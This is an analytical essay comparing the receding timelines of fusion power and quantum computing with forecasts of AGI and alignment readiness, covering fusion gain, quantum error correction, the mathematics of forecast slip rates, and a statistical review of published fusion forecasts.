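# Receding timelines in fusion power and quantum computing, and what they imply for AGI and alignment

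## Fusion, quantum computers, AGI and alignment: the background

Fusion power is electricity made from the heat that light atomic nuclei release when they join. Physicists have worked on it since the 1950s, but no plant sells any yet, and people have long joked that it is thirty years away and always will be. The earliest printed example listed in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* (Popik) is from Business Week in 1990, where the physicist Robert L. Park repeated the joke and added that the figure now seemed to be sixty. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022), who had spent sixty years in the field, gave a version in which the wait matches the age of the research programmes. When they were ten years old, the reactor was ten years away, when they were twenty, it was twenty years away, and so on.

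Some writers now make the same joke about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) opens with the fusion joke and applies it to Silicon Valley's pursuit of AGI. The forum post *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion* offers more of an argument, holding that people understand in detail what a fusion reactor takes and that one is still at least fifteen years off. A critical commenter replied that the comparison mostly measured fusion's success at winning public money, and denied that experts agree the leading reactor design will ever yield useful energy.

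If the joke about fusion also applies to AGI, the forecast dates for AGI will keep receding and there is time to prepare. If it doesn't, the joke is falsely reassuring. Quantum computers have also missed many forecast dates, so they are a second case for comparison.

### Fusion

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mix of two heavy forms of hydrogen: deuterium, with one neutron in its nucleus, and tritium, with two. A deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse to form helium and release a neutron. Both nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which in practice means heating the fuel past 100 million degrees. At much lower temperatures, the electrons already come loose from the nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma, a cloud of charged particles.

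The neutrons carry off about 80% of the energy, according to ITER's *Making it work* (ITER is the large international fusion machine under construction in southern France). Neutrons have no charge, so they fly straight out of the plasma into the surrounding walls, where a power plant would use their heat to make steam. The helium is charged, so it stays in the plasma, and its share of the energy helps keep the fuel hot.

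No solid container survives contact with such a plasma. One solution is the tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel whose magnets keep the plasma circulating away from the walls. The plasma is about a millionth as dense as the atmosphere, according to *Fusion conditions* by the European research consortium EUROfusion, and the magnetic field is some 10,000 times as strong as the Earth's. The other main approach confines the fuel only briefly. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, 192 laser beams heat a target containing a small fuel capsule, and the resulting X-rays crush the capsule so quickly that part of the fuel fuses before it flies apart.

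Either way, the plasma's density, temperature and confinement time must all be high at once. Density determines how often nuclei meet, temperature determines how hard they collide, and confinement time is how long the plasma keeps its heat. Physicists often multiply the three to get the triple product. A plasma reaches ignition when it keeps itself hot without outside heating. For deuterium-tritium fuel, EUROfusion says this takes a triple product of about 5 × 10²¹ (in particles per cubic metre, times seconds, times thousands of electronvolts). JET, a European tokamak in England, has passed 10²¹.

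The triple product can mislead on its own, though. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains the physics that John Lawson worked out in 1955. Below 4.3 thousand electronvolts, or about 50 million degrees, a deuterium-tritium plasma radiates more power than it gets back from the helium its fusion reactions produce. Adding fuel does not help, because the loss and the gain both grow with the square of the density. So a machine can make up for low density with long confinement, or the reverse, but neither can make up for a plasma that is too cold. The follow-up paper, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), describes a shot in the MagLIF experiment at Sandia National Laboratories that reached a triple product above 10²¹, enough to look like breakeven on a simple chart, at a temperature far too low for it.

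What an energy planner cares about is the fusion gain, written Q:

Q = fusion power produced ÷ heating power delivered to the plasma

Laser fusion comes in pulses, so its ratio uses energy instead of power, with the laser energy that reaches the target as the input. At Q = 1, or breakeven, the reactions release as much energy as the heating puts in. The JET and ITER figures below come from ITER, and the laser figures come from ITER, Wurzel and Hsu, and the Russian news report *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026).

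| Machine | Heating in | Fusion out | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| JET (tokamak), best result, 1997 | 24 MW | 16 MW | 0.67 |
| NIF (laser), December 2022 | 2.05 MJ | 3.15 MJ | 1.5 |
| NIF (laser), April 2025 | 2.08 MJ | 8.6 MJ | 4.1 |
| ITER (tokamak), design goal | 50 MW | 500 MW | 10 |

No tokamak has yet reached Q = 1. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private American company, hopes that its SPARC machine will be the first, and plans to switch it on in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan's Fujikura* (2026). In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog, Shankland (2026) acknowledges that only one fusion machine of any kind has reached Q = 1 so far.

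Breakeven in this sense falls far short of what a power station needs, because Q leaves out the electricity that the plant itself consumes for the magnets, the refrigeration and the losses in the heating systems. In an example with assumed round numbers, a tokamak's heating systems turn half of their electricity into plasma heat, and its turbines turn 40% of all the heat into electricity. The plant then draws 100 MW of electricity to put 50 MW into the plasma. At Q = 1, it has 100 MW of heat and generates 40 MW of electricity, less than half of what the heating systems draw. At Q = 10, it has 550 MW of heat and generates 220 MW, but the heating systems use nearly half of that, and the magnets and refrigeration need power too.

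That is why estimates of the gain a useful plant needs are higher. EUROfusion puts it between 10 and 50. Wurzel and Hsu put it at about 20 for magnetic machines and about 100 for lasers, which use far more electricity than they deliver to the target as light. ITER will not generate electricity. According to the project, its designers chose a gain of 10 because a higher one would have required a bigger machine or stronger magnets, and more money, and 10 was enough for the science.

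### Quantum computers

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1 that lasts until someone measures it. Several qubits can also become entangled, so that no description of one is complete without the others. A quantum algorithm manipulates these combinations so that wrong answers cancel out and right ones reinforce each other.

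The steering works only while the qubits stay isolated. Any stray interaction, from heat for instance, entangles a qubit with its environment and spoils the superposition, a process called decoherence. As Scientific American's *Quantum computing is reaching its make-or-break moment* explains, qubits built from superconducting circuits decohere within tens of microseconds. Single trapped atoms last for milliseconds but work more slowly, so both kinds complete about the same number of operations before they decohere.

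Useful algorithms need far more operations than that. *Blueprinting quantum computing systems* (2023) puts the error rate needed to factor numbers longer than 1,024 bits on bare hardware at around 10⁻¹⁴ per qubit, or one error in a hundred trillion operations. Engineers planning real machines usually assume about one error in a thousand.

Error correction is meant to close that gap. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. This doesn't work for qubits, because an unknown qubit cannot be copied and measuring one destroys its superposition. Quantum error correction instead spreads the information of one protected "logical" qubit over many entangled "physical" qubits, which are the noisy hardware units. It then repeatedly measures whether groups of neighbouring qubits still agree, which shows where an error has occurred without revealing the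 information itself. The mathematician Peter Shor's first code of this kind used nine physical qubits for one logical qubit, as *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022) describes.

Every added qubit is also another possible source of error. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) sets out the textbook result that a bigger code makes the logical qubit more reliable, in principle without limit, if the physical error rate is below a threshold, and less reliable if the rate is above it.

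In the surface code, a leading design, a logical qubit of "distance" d takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits: 17 for distance 3, 49 for distance 5, and 97 for distance 7. Each of these steps divides the logical error rate by roughly the threshold divided by the physical error rate. Going from 17 qubits to 97 therefore divides the logical error rate by about 4 if the physical error rate is half the threshold, and by about 100 if it is a tenth of the threshold. This is why small improvements in hardware can greatly reduce the number of qubits needed. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports a distance-7 code working below the threshold on a 105-qubit chip at Google.

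The best-known use for such a machine is breaking codes. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. In RSA-2048 the product is 2,048 bits long, a little over 600 decimal digits. Anyone may know the product, but only the holder of the two primes can read the messages, and no known method lets ordinary computers find the primes in practical time. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* describes a method, first presented by Shor in 1994, for finding them on a quantum computer in a number of steps that grows only as a modest power of the number of digits.

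A quantum computer can factor a number by finding the period of a repeating pattern. For example, when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is four. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49 share factors with 15: 48 shares 3, and 50 shares 5. For a 600-digit number, the period is far too long to find by trying powers in turn, but a quantum computer can work on a superposition of a vast number of powers at once and extract the period.

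A cryptographically relevant quantum computer is one that can break RSA-2048 in practical time. Nobody has one, but published estimates of the number of physical qubits needed have fallen. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated 20 million, and *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) estimated under a million.

### AGI and alignment readiness

The working definition of AGI here is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Others use the term quite differently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces it to Shane Legg, who suggested it in 2001 as a book title without knowing that Mark Gubrud had used it before him. Definitions have multiplied since:

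- OpenAI's charter, one of many texts that *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects, has "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The same paper cites reporting that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test, systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.
- Expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.
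- *A Definition of AGI* (2025) asks for the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory. On its scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory the worst gap.

Different definitions of AGI can be met years apart. A superb programming assistant might earn $100 billion in profit and still fail on long-term memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recalls the dispute over a 2023 claim that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of general intelligence, in which people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

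Fusion has had a milder version of the same problem. Wurzel and Hsu note that a NIF shot in August 2021 achieved ignition by one definition, and that a shot in December 2022 was the first to achieve it by another. But the choice of definition moved the date by sixteen months, and anyone can check Q with a single division. By contrast, two people can read the same AGI forecast, watch the same events and disagree about whether it came true, so the forecast means little without the definition its author used.

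Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. Alignment readiness means having, before anyone builds or releases a given AI system, methods that can make it reliably act as intended and sufficient evidence that those methods work. The evidence matters as much as the methods, because an untested method gives a developer no grounds for going ahead, even if it happens to work. Readiness is also specific to each system. Unlike the temperature at which deuterium and tritium fuse, which is fixed, the requirements for alignment can change between models, so a laboratory might be ready for this year's model but not for the next one.

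### Reference classes and the two questions

A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes are used to predict a new one. A builder estimating how long a kitchen will take can add up the time for each task or look at how long the last twenty kitchens took. The second method is often more accurate, partly because people underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar ones ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this tendency, called the planning fallacy, in 1979.

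The weak point is the choice of reference class. Kitchens are similar enough to compare with one another, but AGI has no obvious equivalent. The forecast depends on whether one groups it with fusion, as a grand scientific goal that has disappointed for decades, with other software, or with inventions that arrived before experts expected them.

The first question is whether AGI belongs in the same class as fusion, judging by how the forecasts have changed and what caused the delays. The second is whether alignment readiness does. The answers may differ, and the dangerous case is that AGI arrives roughly when forecast while the date for alignment readiness keeps being pushed back.

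## How to tell a receding timeline from an ordinary delay

Large projects often run late, and most of them finish anyway. A timeline recedes when, over a long period, the forecast date slips by about a year for every year that passes. Telling a receding timeline from an ordinary delay takes two measures.

### Horizon and slip rate

Suppose that in year t someone forecasts that a technology will arrive in year D(t). The forecast horizon is the number of years still to go:

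H(t) = D(t) − t

The slip rate, s, is the number of years the forecast date, D, moves later for each year that passes, or dD/dt. With only two forecasts, it is the change in the date divided by the time between the forecasts. If a forecast made in 2000 points to 2020 and one made in 2010 points to 2025, the date has moved five years in ten, so the slip rate is 0.5.

Each passing year takes one year off the horizon, and slippage puts s years back on. The horizon therefore shrinks by 1 − s every year. If s stays constant and below 1, a horizon that starts at H₀ runs out after this many years:

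H₀ ÷ (1 − s)

| Slip rate | Forecast date, each year | Horizon, each year | A 10-year forecast comes true after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | moves one year earlier | shrinks by two years | 5 years |
| 0 | stays put | shrinks by one year | 10 years |
| 0.5 | moves half a year later | shrinks by half a year | 20 years |
| 0.9 | moves about eleven months later | shrinks by about five weeks | 100 years |
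| 1 | moves one year later | stays the same | never |
| 2 | moves two years later | grows by one year | never |

Ordinary delays have slip rates between 0 and 1. The formula also gives the average slip rate of a finished project. One that was supposed to take 10 years and took 25 had an average of 1 − 10/25, or 0.6. Any project that eventually finishes has an average below 1, however late it is.

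A few years of slippage aren't enough to tell a receding timeline from an ordinary delay, because slip rates of 0.9 and 1 look alike for a long time. At a rate of 0.9, a ten-year horizon shrinks to nine years after a decade, and the technology arrives after a century. At a rate of 1, the horizon stays at ten years and the technology never arrives. People forecast in round numbers, so nobody would notice the difference after a decade.

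### Constant horizons without a mistake

The joke that fusion is always thirty years away describes a slip rate of exactly 1, meaning the predicted date moves one year later every year. A good forecaster could also produce this record, so it isn't proof of bad forecasting.

A technology that depends on one lucky discovery might behave like a radioactive atom, which is no more likely to decay in the next hour because it has already lasted a long time. If the chance of success is about 2.3% every year, the median wait is 30 years, meaning that success is as likely to come before then as after. The median remaining wait is still 30 years after one decade of failure or five, so a forecaster would be right to keep giving the same estimate. The probability of no success after t years is 0.5^(t/30), so about 20% of such technologies would still not exist after 70 years.

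This defence weakens quickly for shorter horizons. If the median wait were 20 years, the chance of 70 years without success would be about 9%, and if it were 10 years, less than 1%. Anyone who says "thirty years" on these grounds must also accept a one-in-ten chance of waiting a hundred years or more, a possibility that people don't usually include when they present a construction schedule.

A constant yearly chance also assumes that failure teaches nothing. Usually it does teach something, because each failed year suggests that the problem is harder than it looked. The simplest way to allow for this is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician. It starts by treating every possible yearly chance, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(n + 2), and the chance of getting through m more years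 without success is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of m more years without success after n years of failure falls to one half when m = n + 1. The median further wait is therefore n + 1 years, which is 11 years after ten years of failure and 71 after seventy. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) apply the rule to a region that has had no earthquake for ten years and get a chance of 11/21 for another ten quiet years. They also point out that the result depends on the unit of time, since counting the decade as one trial instead of ten gives 2/3. Their corrected version removes this flaw, and its median further wait is exactly the time already elapsed.

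In Turchi's letter to Physics Today, the predicted wait for fusion always matched the age of the research programmes. When the programmes were ten years old, the implied date was year 20, and when they were twenty, it was year 40. The date therefore slipped 20 years in 10, a slip rate of 2. This is worse than the usual joke, in which the wait stays constant, because here the wait grows. Turchi was recalling briefings he had heard, not tabulating them, but he was right that in this pattern "the only time scale is the elapsed time". Someone who knew nothing about fusion except how long people had been working on it would give the same forecasts.

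The same arithmetic appears in Lindy's law, the observation that things like technologies can be expected to last longer the older they already are. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) gives the formula. If the expected remaining wait is a times the age, the slip rate is 1 + a, so any forecaster who reasons this way will move the predicted date back by more than a year each year.

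Ignorance excuses such forecasts only when it is genuine. In 1993 the physicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that anything has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argued that the rule makes sense only for things with no identifiable time scale of their own. Dogs have a known lifespan, and someone who knows it should use it. To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs and offered Gott $1,000 bets, at two to one in Gott's favour, that each of the six oldest would die before doubling its age. Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

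Research programmes have time scales too, such as how long it takes to build a machine, run it and learn from the results. A director who promises a reactor in ten years claims to know these time scales. If the promise fails and the director then promises one in twenty years, the director can't defend the change by claiming to have known only the programme's age.

Turchi's own counter-example is electric rocket propulsion. Engineers used to tell the same thirty-year joke about it, but hundreds of spacecraft now use it. He attributes this success to frequent tests with quick results, which gave the field a measure of progress other than its age. He worries that fusion experiments are too large and expensive for the same approach, but hopes smaller designs from startups will help, though his letter lists his affiliation as Compact Fusion Systems.

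With no years on record, Laplace's rule gives even odds of success in the first year, which is far too high for most inventions. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting from a lower chance based on comparable cases. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their version has the same problem, although it matters less once the record is long.

A failure can also raise the chance that the next attempt works while lowering the chance that any attempt will. Suppose a field has four candidate designs. Each has a 20% chance of being the one that works, and there is a 20% chance that none does. After three have failed, the chance that the fourth works has risen from 20% to 50%, while the chance that any design works has fallen from 80% to 50%. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk and Lipson, 1994) describes this counterintuitive combination. An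 engineer who says "we have never been closer" and a sceptic who says "it may never work" could both be reading the same evidence correctly.

### Which way revisions should go

An unbiased forecaster should not be able to predict which way her next revision will go. If she says 2040 but expects to say 2045 next year, she has reason to say 2045 now. Her current average date should therefore equal the average of the dates she might give later. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

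The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). Successive revisions to a forecast of the same event should be uncorrelated, so the direction of one revision should not help predict the direction of the next. He examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found positive correlations in 50 of 51 tests, meaning that forecasters who had revised in one direction tended to do so again.

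Wishful thinking is one possible cause of repeated delays, and slow updating is another. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) studied about 1,200 forecast adjustments by four major forecasters and their consensus. They found that forecasters absorbed new information slowly, which was consistent with a reluctance to make large, sudden changes. A manager with the same reluctance, on learning that a project needs ten more years, might announce five two-year delays, one after another. The same habit would also slow the response to good news, so the date would move earlier in small steps.

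The constant-chance forecaster seems to break the martingale rule, since her date moves later every year that nothing happens. But those are only the years without success. With a median wait of 30 years, the average wait is about 43, because some waits are very long. In most years the average date moves one year later. In about 2.3% of years the technology arrives, and the date jumps 43 years earlier. Multiplying 43 by 2.3% gives one year, so the two cancel out. (The rule is exact for averages and only approximate for medians, which is what many published forecasts are.)

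The forum post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues that a steady rise in worry can be rational. Its example is someone who thinks that either AI will cause a catastrophe or somebody will solve alignment first. To that person, each year without a solution makes catastrophe slightly more likely, while a proven solution would make it much less likely.

A long drift in one direction is a good reason to suspect bias, though well short of proof. One way to weigh this evidence is to compare two forecasters who both say thirty years. The first is right about the odds, and the second is hopelessly optimistic about something centuries away. The second would almost certainly see 70 years pass without success, while the first would see this about one time in five. Such a record therefore favours hopeless optimism by about five to one, before considering anything else we know.

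Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational forecaster if we don't know how widely the outcome could vary. For every such sequence, there is some process that would make it likely even if the forecaster updated rationally. A series of arrival dates without ranges is this kind of evidence, so it is worth asking forecasters for a range as well. A ten-year slip counts heavily against someone who said "thirty years, give or take three", but it is unremarkable for someone who said "anywhere from ten to a hundred".

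Probabilities are easier to judge because they must lie between 0 and 1. Augenblick and Rabin show that someone who starts at even odds and then swings between 10% and 90% eight times is very unlikely to be updating rationally. But their method cannot show that a single run of very small changes is irrational, and a receding timeline often consists of small changes. The remedy is to pool cases. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) considers combining forecasts of different events to get a more powerful test when there are few forecasts of each. For technologies, the pool has to include those that arrived early. A sample drawn from jokes about late technologies would leave them out.

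### Late projects, moved goals and new forecasters

A single late project is the simplest thing to mistake for a receding timeline. If a test reactor opens ten years behind schedule, the date for commercial power moves by ten years only if nobody can go ahead without it, and a rival design might be on time. The delay is firm evidence about that reactor and its managers, but weaker evidence about the field. Identifying a receding timeline requires a series of forecasts of the same goal, preferably from many people over several decades.

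The goal may also change. Suppose a physicist in 2000 predicts breakeven within twenty years, and another in 2020 predicts commercial fusion power within twenty years. A chart labelled "fusion" would show a slip rate of 1, but the forecasts concern different achievements, and the first could have come true on time. A company can also switch to an easier goal and declare success.

The best protection is to fix a prediction's wording in advance. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks attached dates to a list of predictions in *Predictions Scorecard*, using three set forms: "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after the end of 2049. He has since marked them right or wrong as the dates allow.

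Finally, the forecasters may change. Suppose each newcomer to a field predicts success in twenty years, never revises that date, and leaves once it has passed. Each person's slip rate is 0, but the newest forecast is always twenty years ahead, so the slip rate of the series is 1. These forecasters may still be biased, but the bias lies in who joins the field and what they believe on arrival, not in a failure to learn from missed dates, since each person leaves after missing one.

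The history of AI forecasts has this problem. In a review updated in September 2016, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy noted that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A trend line through all of these forecasts would mostly reflect differences between the groups.

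Surveys can do better by comparing new samples with old ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a late-2019 survey that included researchers its organisers had not contacted before. Their views on advanced AI were similar to those of respondents to an earlier survey. If their views had differed, it would have been hard to tell whether researchers had changed their minds or the survey had reached different researchers.

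### The Maes–Garreau claim

One well-known theory holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just in time for the forecaster to enjoy them, which would explain why new forecasters keep the horizon constant. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted that humans would be able to copy their minds into computers. According to Brooks, then her colleague, she plotted each predicted date against the year the forecaster would turn seventy, and the two matched every time.

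Maes never wrote up the talk or kept the data. Fourteen years later, in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly named the idea after her and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed a similar hope about other technologies. In Kelly's version, most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the forecaster's lifetime.

If forecasters tended to predict success within their own lifetimes, the predicted date could recede without anyone revising a forecast. A forecaster aged 45 who expects to live to 80 would predict success in 35 years or less. A generation later, another 45-year-old would do the same.

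Kelly's own evidence is thin. He collected predictions of the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses humans and change becomes too fast to foresee, and found that about half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100. That test is easy to pass, because any forecast of less than 60 years by a 40-year-old would count, even if death had no influence on it.

Better tests of AI forecasts found almost no tendency for people to predict AI just before their own deaths. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. Sotala subtracted each forecaster's predicted wait for AI from their remaining life expectancy and plotted the result against age. A result near zero would mean the forecaster expected AI around the time of their death. Most results were decades away from zero, with at most a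 very weak effect around the age of fifty, according to the forum post *AI timeline predictions*. Armstrong and Sotala did find support for the saying that AI is always 15 to 25 years away.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used another method on a later version of the data. Older people have fewer years left, so under the theory they should predict much shorter waits. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

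A spreadsheet error produced the 2012 paper's finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains the error, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. This is no reason to discard the age test, which doesn't depend on separating experts from other people.

The theory could still hold for the predictions that first inspired it. AI Impacts points out that copying one's mind into a computer might save a person from death, whereas human-level AI would not obviously do so, which leaves less motive for wishful thinking about human-level AI. *AI timeline predictions* considers a more cynical explanation for long horizons, that a forecaster who names a date thirty years away gets the credit now and will have retired before anyone can check. It suggests that even thirty years may be longer than necessary,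 since so few people check predictions.

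## How many years away fusion has been said to be

### Forecasts from 1951 to 1988

Early forecasters of fusion power had some reason to expect quick success. Physicists had built a working fission reactor only four years after discovering fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. In 1951 Lyman Spitzer, an astrophysicist at Princeton, planned three fusion machines, each larger than the last. According to IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), he expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible. If it was, he expected the third machine to be running within a decade as a prototype power reactor at 100 million degrees. The third machine reached one million degrees, and Princeton rebuilt it as a tokamak in 1970.

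The best-known early forecast came in August 1955, when the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He predicted that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" (IAEA, 2008). TIME's *The Atomic Future* reported this as a forecast of useful electric power by 1975, and said Bhabha considered it conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, replied that fusion was a long-range project.

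Bhabha's forecast failed, although another IAEA text says that he was right "in some sense", because within twenty years tokamaks were confining plasma at around ten million degrees and producing neutrons. He can't have meant a laboratory plasma that consumed far more energy than it released, because he also said that once his method existed, the world's energy problem would be solved forever. When he was asked at the next Geneva conference, in 1958, how much longer fusion would take, he answered "Twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems. Three years had passed, so his date had slipped by a year at most.

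By then fusion had already had its first public embarrassment. ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell in England, ran a current through its plasma and used the current's magnetic field to squeeze it. In August 1957 it began to produce neutrons. On 24 January 1958 John Cockcroft, the head of British nuclear research, told 400 journalists that the number of neutrons was about what fusion would produce, but that nobody had proved where they came from. The journalists pressed him until he said he was "90 percent certain" that it was fusion (ITER, *Sixty years ago*). Most newspapers promised electricity from seawater in 20 years (Pease, 2008, *The story of 'Britain's Sputnik'*). Four days after the press conference, an MP asked in the British Parliament about the "successful experiment" (Hansard, 1958).

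Less than four months later, Harwell withdrew the claim. Neutrons from hot fuel should fly out evenly in all directions. More of ZETA's flew in one direction than in others, and that direction reversed when the experimenters reversed the current. Instabilities in the plasma had accelerated a small number of nuclei, while the rest of the fuel was too cold to fuse.

In September 1958, Cockcroft closed the second Geneva conference with a much more careful forecast. He agreed with Peter Thonemann, a leader of the British work, that break-even might well take ten years. It would then take at least another ten to learn whether an economic power station was practicable. That would be around 1978 at the earliest, the year by which newspapers had promised fusion electricity. Edward Teller, the American hydrogen-bomb physicist, forecast that fusion would take until the end of the century. That same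 month, an IAEA official wrote in an internal memo that all specialists already knew industrial fusion was very far away. Published forecasts may therefore have been more hopeful than specialists' private views.

Ten years later, David Rose said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that. *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* (Temming) reprints his forecast from Science News of 17 February 1968. The headline was "Power within 30 years", but the two stages add up to 25 to 35 years.

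| Year | Forecaster | Goal | Implied arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Spitzer | prototype power reactor | about 1961 |
| 1955 | Bhabha | controlled fusion energy | 1975 |
| 1958 | Thonemann and Cockcroft | break-even | 1968 |
| 1958 | Thonemann and Cockcroft | knowing whether a power station is practicable | 1978 or later |
| 1958 | Teller | practical use | by 2000 |
| 1968 | Rose | power on the grid | 1993 to 2003 |
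| 1972 | Robert Hirsch | break-even | about 1982 |

In 1958, Thonemann and Cockcroft said break-even was ten years away. Hirsch took over the American government's fusion programme in 1972 and planned machines that he hoped would break even within ten years, so the slip rate between the two forecasts was 1. The National Ignition Facility reached break-even in 2022, 64 years after the 1958 forecast, which makes the average slip rate over that period 1 − 10/64, or 0.84. The facility is not a tokamak, the kind of machine on which Hirsch had placed most of his hopes.

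The predicted date for fusion electricity moved from Bhabha's 1975 to 1998, the middle of Rose's range, in thirteen years. The slip rate is about 1.8, although the two predictions came from different people. According to IFP, physicists were already joking in the 1970s that a reactor was "always just 20 years away".

Optimism returned in the 1980s as a generation of large tokamaks started up. In December 1988 Paul Thomas of JET and another British-based researcher told Physics World that the next generation of experiments should reach ignition. Thirty years later, most of those experiments had come to nothing or were running very late, and Thomas told Windridge (2018), in *Nuclear fusion*, that "the optimism of 30 years ago has been rather thoroughly dissipated."

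### Takeda's review of 45 publications

Historians tend to pick out memorable forecasts, but Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected them more deliberately in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* They searched three academic databases for phrases such as "years away", followed up references, and ended up with 45 publications. The collection nominally covers 1985 to 2022, though the earliest publication is from 1986. They included government reports, editorials and magazine articles as well as journal papers, and they acknowledge that the search was not systematic.

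They took the number of years each publication gave, using the middle of any range. They then sorted the estimates into those for a demonstration plant (the first to send fusion power to the grid) and those for a commercial plant (the first on the market). Where the text didn't make clear which kind of plant was meant, they decided from the context. Because some publications gave more than one number, the list has 23 entries for demonstration plants and 26 for commercial plants.

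Takeda and colleagues fitted a straight line and a curve to each group. The curves fit better. They show the expected wait growing until the 2000s and then shrinking, with a peak of 29.2 years for demonstration in 2006 and 53.0 years for commercial plants in 2001. From the demonstration curve they took four values, ten years apart, which can be turned into dates:

| Year | Fitted wait for a demonstration plant | Implied arrival date | Slip rate since the previous row |
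|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 | 0 |

(The paper counts back from 2023, but its curve gives these values for the years shown. Counting from 2023 makes every date a year later and leaves the slip rates alone.)

On this reading, the predicted date for fusion receded by nearly two years per year in the 1990s and by almost exactly one year per year in the 2000s, as the joke implies, and then stopped receding. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the saying "is proven wrong, technically speaking".

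The straight lines offer little support for this. In them, the wait shrinks by 2.5 years per decade for demonstration plants and 4.3 for commercial plants, equivalent to slip rates of 0.75 and 0.57. Both would be ordinary delays. But neither trend is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.17). If there were no trend, chance would produce one at least this steep about one time in five or six. Each line accounts for less than 8% of the variation. For demonstration plants, the 95% confidence interval on the slip rate runs from about 0.35 to 1.15, so a rate of 1 also fits the data.

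(One sentence in the paper attaches the two slopes to the wrong goals, and the next sentence and the table reverse them. Refitting the line to the 23 demonstration entries gives a slope of −0.25, so the table is right.)

The curves are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004, but the early part of the demonstration curve is based on very few statements. Only one of the 23 entries dates from before 2000, a 1989 quotation in the past tense: "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away". Everything the curve shows about the 1990s, including the slip rate of 1.9, depends on that quotation. A careers guide from 1992, which Popik quotes but Takeda and colleagues don't list, put a successful demonstration 25 to 40 years away, well above the 19.3 on the curve.

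Whether the straight line is statistically significant also depends on that one entry. Without it, the wait shrinks by 5.7 years per decade, with a p-value of about 0.02. If a 2004 entry with a range of 26 to 66 years is also dropped, the wait shrinks by only 3.9 years per decade and the p-value rises to about 0.06. The result changes too much with two of the 23 statements to settle whether there has been progress since 2000.

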